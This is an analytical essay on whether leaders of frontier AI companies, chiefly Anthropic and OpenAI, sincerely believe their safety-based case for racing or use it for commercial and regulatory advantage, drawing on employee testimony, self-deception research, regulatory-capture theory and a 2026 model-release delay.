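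Others express their doubts and stay. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the company was trying its best. Amodei had given similar odds in a 2022 internal memo, writing of a "20 to 30 percent chance" of AGI destroying or permanently stunting humanity, according to court records quoted by Slashdot. Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic really believe in the danger is therefore well supported.

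The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* shows how common such views are among current employees. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed it, asking the American government to regulate AI and slow its pace. They kept working and asked for a rule for all companies, which is consistent with the "better us" argument. Altman had helped with the wording, so signing was probably not very risky for OpenAI's staff, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would accept a delay that hurt only their own employer.

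Researchers give a wider range of motives off the record. The journalist Jasmine Sun has held hour-long private interviews with people at frontier labs, which she described to Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, some thought the technology was coming regardless, and some wanted to secure their own future in case automation left everyone else in a "permanent underclass". Sun said a few influential people in the field didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge, though she doesn't think this is common inside the labs.

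Someone who fears joining an underclass has as much reason to work at the most careless lab as at the most careful one. A researcher could easily have this fear and also believe that their employer makes the world safer, and might not know which motivated them more. Sun also says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, and that this steers impressionable young people away from safety work. Her interviews are not a survey, and nobody can check them, but the people she spoke to had no audience to impress and so had less reason to give the official answer.

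### What leavers can and can't tell us

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms, Altman apologized, OpenAI released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The silence of people who left OpenAI before then is therefore only weak evidence that they had no complaints.

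An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had also included such terms. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Employees still have other reasons to keep quiet. According to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a former employee told the Washington Post that Anthropic had investigated a leak of Amodei's views on money from the Middle East and dismissed the person it identified as the source. Companies commonly dismiss people for leaks, but this still discourages others from describing internal debates.

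Former employees who own shares in a company have a financial interest in what they say about it. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic stock would have vested, so he gains nothing if the company's value rises. That makes him more credible about Anthropic than someone who waited for their stock to vest, although he still holds shares in OpenAI, which he also criticized. Opponents see his exit as part of a campaign for regulation. He did take advice from people in AI safety who then spread his message, but he says he had already decided to leave.

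People who leave are also unusual. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that its "regrettable attrition", presumably the loss of staff it wanted to keep, was 1% over the 12 months to September 2026. To take invented proportions, if a fifth of such staff had serious doubts and doubters were five times as likely to leave as everyone else, more than half of those who left would be doubters, and their accounts would make the company look more troubled than it is. But about 97% of the doubters would still be there at the end of the year. Low attrition has several possible causes, including shares that were about to become saleable and interviews that screen recruits for agreement with the mission.

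Critics of the labs are also less likely to hear from people who saw the danger and never joined one. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a researcher from the group ACS says that in early 2023 its members decided not to publish their ideas for making language models more capable. He says the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He points out that Kokotajlo became known for his integrity because he had joined OpenAI before resigning. Someone who saw the problem sooner and never joined could not have resigned in public.

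Memory and hindsight also limit these accounts. Vendrov wrote three years after the events, with few notes, and summarizes conversations instead of quoting them. Ngo judges decisions from 2018 to 2022 knowing the effects of ChatGPT, which the people making those decisions did not know. Coxon spoke within days of leaving Anthropic, but he had spent only four months there.

Above all, hardly any of this testimony concerns laws. Most of these former employees did research, and none describes a meeting at which a company decided to oppose or weaken a bill. Vendrov says he favoured emotional moments partly because sharing them doesn't break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Such agreements are meant to keep things like discussions of lobbying strategy private. Nobody who worked on OpenAI's letter about SB 1047 or Anthropic's draft federal bill seems to have publicly described how their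 colleagues argued about it.

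## How sincerity and self-interest can be told apart

No participant has described how these companies argued about bills, so outsiders have to infer motives from public conduct. Company leaders can believe the "better us" argument and also use it because it benefits them, although commentators often ask which of the two they are doing. Evidence that a leader is sincere therefore doesn't rule out self-interest.

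### How a convenient belief can be sincere

Deceiving yourself sounds impossible if it works like deceiving someone else. A liar knows the truth and hides it from the victim, and nobody can be both at once. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), the philosopher Alfred Mele answers that self-deception needs neither an intention to deceive nor any secret knowledge of the truth. He sets out four conditions that are together enough for it:

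1. The person comes to hold a false belief.
2. They treat the relevant evidence in a way that their wishes have biased.
3. This biased treatment is what leads them to the belief.
4. The evidence they have supports the opposite belief better.

Someone who meets all four conditions fully believes the claim. But the first condition requires the claim to be false, so a leader who is right that the world is safer with his company in front doesn't meet it, however biased his reasoning was.

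Mele explains the bias partly by the fact that people demand more evidence for a belief if being wrong about it would hurt them badly. Suppose a chief executive is unsure whether rivals would pause if his company did. He thinks that pausing alone would hurt the company nine times as much as carrying on when the rivals would have paused too. To protect the company, he should pause only if he is more than 90% sure that they would follow. This is sensible, but it becomes bias if he is 70% sure, decides not to risk it, and gradually comes to believe that the rivals would have raced on. His calculation also leaves out harm to the public. If including it made the two mistakes equally bad, he should pause whenever he is more than 50% sure.

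In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. People who believe their own story don't have to remember two versions of events and are less likely to look nervous, and others forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. The evolutionary claim is disputed, partly because people in laboratory studies detect lies only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that liars run little risk of being caught. But it fits the debating competitions, where people's beliefs shifted while they prepared to persuade others. The same could happen to the founder of an AI company, who spends years persuading recruits, investors and senators.

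If either account is right, a leader's obvious conviction tells us very little about whether self-interest helped to produce it.

### Why a bad motive doesn't refute an argument

A self-interested recommendation can still be correct. A surgeon who is paid per operation may recommend one because of the money, even when the patient does have a broken hip. Motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Anyone can read a bill and see whether it covers xAI as well as OpenAI, so OpenAI's motives are irrelevant to that question. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic can tell how much safety research it would lose in a six-month halt, so its interest in the answer is a good reason to give its estimate less weight.

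Giving a claim less weight doesn't mean believing the opposite. If a company would call a bill badly drafted whether or not it was, its complaint isn't evidence either way, and we still have to read the bill to judge the drafting.

### Five tests

One test is whether the company accepts a rule that costs it money. If it does, the danger it talks about has at least some influence on its conduct, which counts against the danger being purely a pretext. Musk passed this test when he backed SB 1047, which could have delayed xAI while it was trying to catch up, though he was also suing a company that opposed the bill. Passing doesn't show that the belief is well founded, because people also make sacrifices for beliefs they have talked themselves into.

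One test is whether a company applies the same standard to itself as to its rivals. This can catch a bias that the company hasn't noticed. Brockman and Sutskever passed the test just in time in 2017, when they saw that their plan would give Musk the same power they feared Hassabis would have. A company may have good reasons to trust itself more than a rival, since it knows more about its own safeguards, but it should be able to state those reasons.

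One test of sincerity is whether a company said in advance what evidence would change its course, because outsiders can then judge whether it followed that evidence. Amodei only partly meets this test. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that safe AI was possible, but he named no result that would create that doubt. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 was more specific about his own position. He wrote down what would make him quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy, and resolved not to count his pay as a reason to stay. But a company can avoid violating its policy by rewriting it first, and another commentator asked what could count as a violation if changing the pause pledge did not.

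If a speaker's reasons change while the conclusion stays the same, the conclusion may rest on something the speaker hasn't mentioned. OpenAI's founders first justified its place at the frontier by saying that a non-profit owed investors nothing, and its leaders found other justifications after it took investors' money. But an honest person with several reasons can also lose one and keep the conclusion, so it helps to ask which of the remaining reasons would change their mind if it failed.

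*Would a disinterested expert agree?* Of the five tests, this one bears most directly on whether the claim is true, but such experts are hard to find. Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", but he is assessing his own work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared just before Anthropic's stock market debut that the company was not a safe AI lab. The coalition had no Anthropic shares to protect, but it was campaigning, so it wasn't disinterested either.

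A company using the argument as a pretext is most likely to fail the test of whether it makes sacrifices for its stated beliefs, because it has no reason to give up more than its reputation is worth. A self-deceived leader may pass this test easily and still fail the others. So a company that points to its sacrifices answers the charge of cynicism but not the charge of bias.

### Is it regulatory capture?

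David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of a sophisticated strategy to achieve regulatory capture by spreading fear, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a public affairs dean at the University of Baltimore, makes a milder version of the charge in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, writing that for such a rich company strict regulation "seems less a brake than a moat". *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar concern about the whole industry among critics of the September proposals, who feared that a slowdown among the largest developers would entrench those companies just as others were trying to catch up.

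Sacks's charge combines a claim about effects with a claim about intentions, and the first can be true without the second. The economist George Stigler, who described regulatory capture in 1971, didn't think it required corrupt regulators. As *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains, he argued that incentives favour industry because one rule change may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies, which will work much harder to get it than the public will to stop it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, likewise define capture by its result, which is regulation that puts private welfare ahead of public welfare.

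Sincere people can help bring about rules that serve someone else's self-interest. The R Street Institute, a think tank wary of regulation, accepts that many AI safety advocates are sincere but applies the old theory of bootleggers and Baptists to them. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Neither group had to share the other's motives, but a safety-focused developer can have both moral and commercial reasons to support a rule.

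Whether the rules would act as a moat depends on how much they cost a challenger. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 0.8% of the $25 billion that Scott Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost. For a challenger that spends $2 billion a year, the same contract would be 10% of the budget. A smaller developer could presumably hire a cheaper evaluator, and the revenue and budget thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most start-ups. But Anthropic would keep some advantage over a company that is big enough for the rules to cover but too small to compete comfortably. That is a reason to scale the duties to a developer's size, but it is weak evidence of why Anthropic proposed them.

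The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture. UA.News reports his argument that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public, and much of the public distrusts the industry. This is a fair answer to the idea that Anthropic is quietly arranging the law for itself. It fits the October draft bill less well, because congressional staff had the text before the public did, and Anthropic promised changes only after it leaked. Tabarrok's argument also does not rule out capture later, because the agency Amodei wants would set technical thresholds for years, and few voters would be watching by then.

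### Should the industry police itself?

Dave Karpf, who studies how technology executives write about the future, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. He doesn't trust Altman or Musk in the same way. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather have the government use its existing powers against the industry than let the industry's leaders design their own supervision.

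Karpf's best example is embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will end up applying for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Moore and colleagues' experiment supports his worry, since even an imaginary client swayed professional auditors. Amodei points out that bank supervisors work inside banks too. Karpf replies that the government requires this and can impose heavy fines.

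Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself and supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. Amodei's November essay asks for compulsory testing and a power to block models. It also proposes keeping companies liable even when they have obeyed the rules, which gives Anthropic no obvious advantage. Karpf was writing in September, when the plan was vaguer. His argument for outside enforcement doesn't depend on that accusation. If leaders can be both sincere and biased, they need an inspector they can't dismiss, even when their intentions are good.

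### The cases against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, bases his case against Anthropic on its promises. He says that its leaders gave early investors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said pushed the frontier. Some employees have replied that holding back was a priority at the time but never a commitment. Samin also objects that Anthropic has no visible procedure for discovering that safe AI is harder than it hoped. He concludes that people should treat it as an ordinary frontier developer until its governance changes.

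Another critic, whom Samin quotes, lists possible explanations for the investors' impression. The investors may have misunderstood Amodei, or he may have put it badly, changed his mind, misled them or confused himself. The critic argues that outsiders needn't choose among these, because nearly all of them are reasons to be more careful about the next reassurance. This approach is practical, since the question of motive may never be settled, but it relies on private conversations that others can't check.

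Remmelt Ellen, another campaigner, judges effects more than motives. He argues that Anthropic's founders "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists" because they sped up AI twice, first by rapidly scaling the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, and that nothing they did later could make up for it. His argument depends largely on his view that nobody can learn to control AGI in time, or perhaps ever. If that is right, safety research has almost no value to offset the lost time. The employee with the written conditions calls Ellen's essay one-sided and says many of its factual claims are wrong. Another reader objects that if worried people avoid frontier work, the main result will be that less worried people do it instead, which is the "better us" argument applied to a career.

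Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, offers a model in which nobody has to be dishonest. He thinks that safety work at frontier developers consists of habits that the company bends or drops when they seriously interfere with its power or its ability to build better models. Its staff then find a responsible-sounding reason for the change or leave. This explains why developers pay for a great deal of cheap safety research. Someone who replied to him adds that a lab's capability researchers mind a delayed release much more than losing 5% of their computing power. If that is right, delays are much better evidence of a company's priorities than budgets.

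The model could easily become impossible to refute, since a believer can describe any sacrifice as publicity. To his credit, Ruthenis said in advance what would change his mind. Early in 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sheehan notes that the Pentagon's threatened punishment could have cost Anthropic far more than the $200 million contract. Ruthenis expected the company to give in, and wrote that he would think noticeably better of it if it lost the partnership at great cost and remained a frontier developer. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which was still among the leading developers in November. Outsiders don't know how much business the company lost, but it seems to have at least partly met his condition. But the dispute was about how customers could use the models, and Anthropic didn't have to build anything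 more slowly.

### The November delay as a costly signal

Economists call an action a costly signal if it involves a sacrifice that a sincere person would accept but someone pretending would not. Anthropic's six-week delay could be one, since it used up time in a close race. But investors hardly seemed to mind. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and WPXI reports that they closed at $106.45, up $14.57.

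Part of that rise was probably unrelated to the delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when traders already had the news.

More importantly, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, according to the same blog post. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it said that it had recently chosen to put off pre-training a new model by more than a month. It listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anyone who read the prospectus could have allowed for the delay before buying shares, so the price movement on 30 November doesn't show how much investors thought the delay would cost.

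How strongly an action shows sincerity depends partly on what the company expected to lose when it acted, whatever happened afterwards. Anthropic decided on the delay before it had sold any shares to the public, when it couldn't be sure how buyers would react. A company that cared only about the listing would have preferred to have no such delay to disclose in its prospectus, although prospectuses contain many warnings and this one gave no dates. By the time Amodei published an essay about the delay, Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion from investors who had been told about it, so the decision is better evidence of sincerity than the essay.

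The blogger believes that Anthropic really did reschedule something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. He also finds the timing of its warnings suspicious. Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on self-improving AI three days after the company confidentially filed to go public. One of Amodei's two essays on pacing came ten days before a product launch, and the other came eleven days after the listing. This pattern is weak evidence, because if a company has a launch or a financing event every 30 days, a date chosen at random has about a 77% chance of falling within 11 days of one.

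Some observers claim that slowing down would benefit developers financially, because a frontier model has only about six months to earn back its cost before a better one replaces it. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month. It would make a profit of $1 billion over six months, or $4 billion if the whole industry slowed down and the model stayed competitive for nine. However, cloud companies, which are among the developers' main backers, have spent heavily on data centres that need years of use to pay for themselves, and they might have less to invest after a slowdown.

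This could be a selfish reason to want a law that slows everyone. It is a poor explanation for a company delaying alone, because rivals would still release new models on schedule and shorten the time its old model could make money. Hornstein also reported in September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that pacing can put customers off.

The delay probably did hurt Anthropic, then, but not so much that a company interested mainly in its reputation would have refused to delay. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to put safety first or reputation first, and that a safety-first company would delay for six weeks with 70% probability and a reputation-first company with 50%. The delay should raise the observer's confidence that Anthropic puts safety first from 50% to only about 58%. If the delay had been six months, and the probabilities were 40%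 and 5%, confidence would rise to about 89%. Anthropic will face a harder choice in January if its safeguards aren't ready and a rival has just released a better model.
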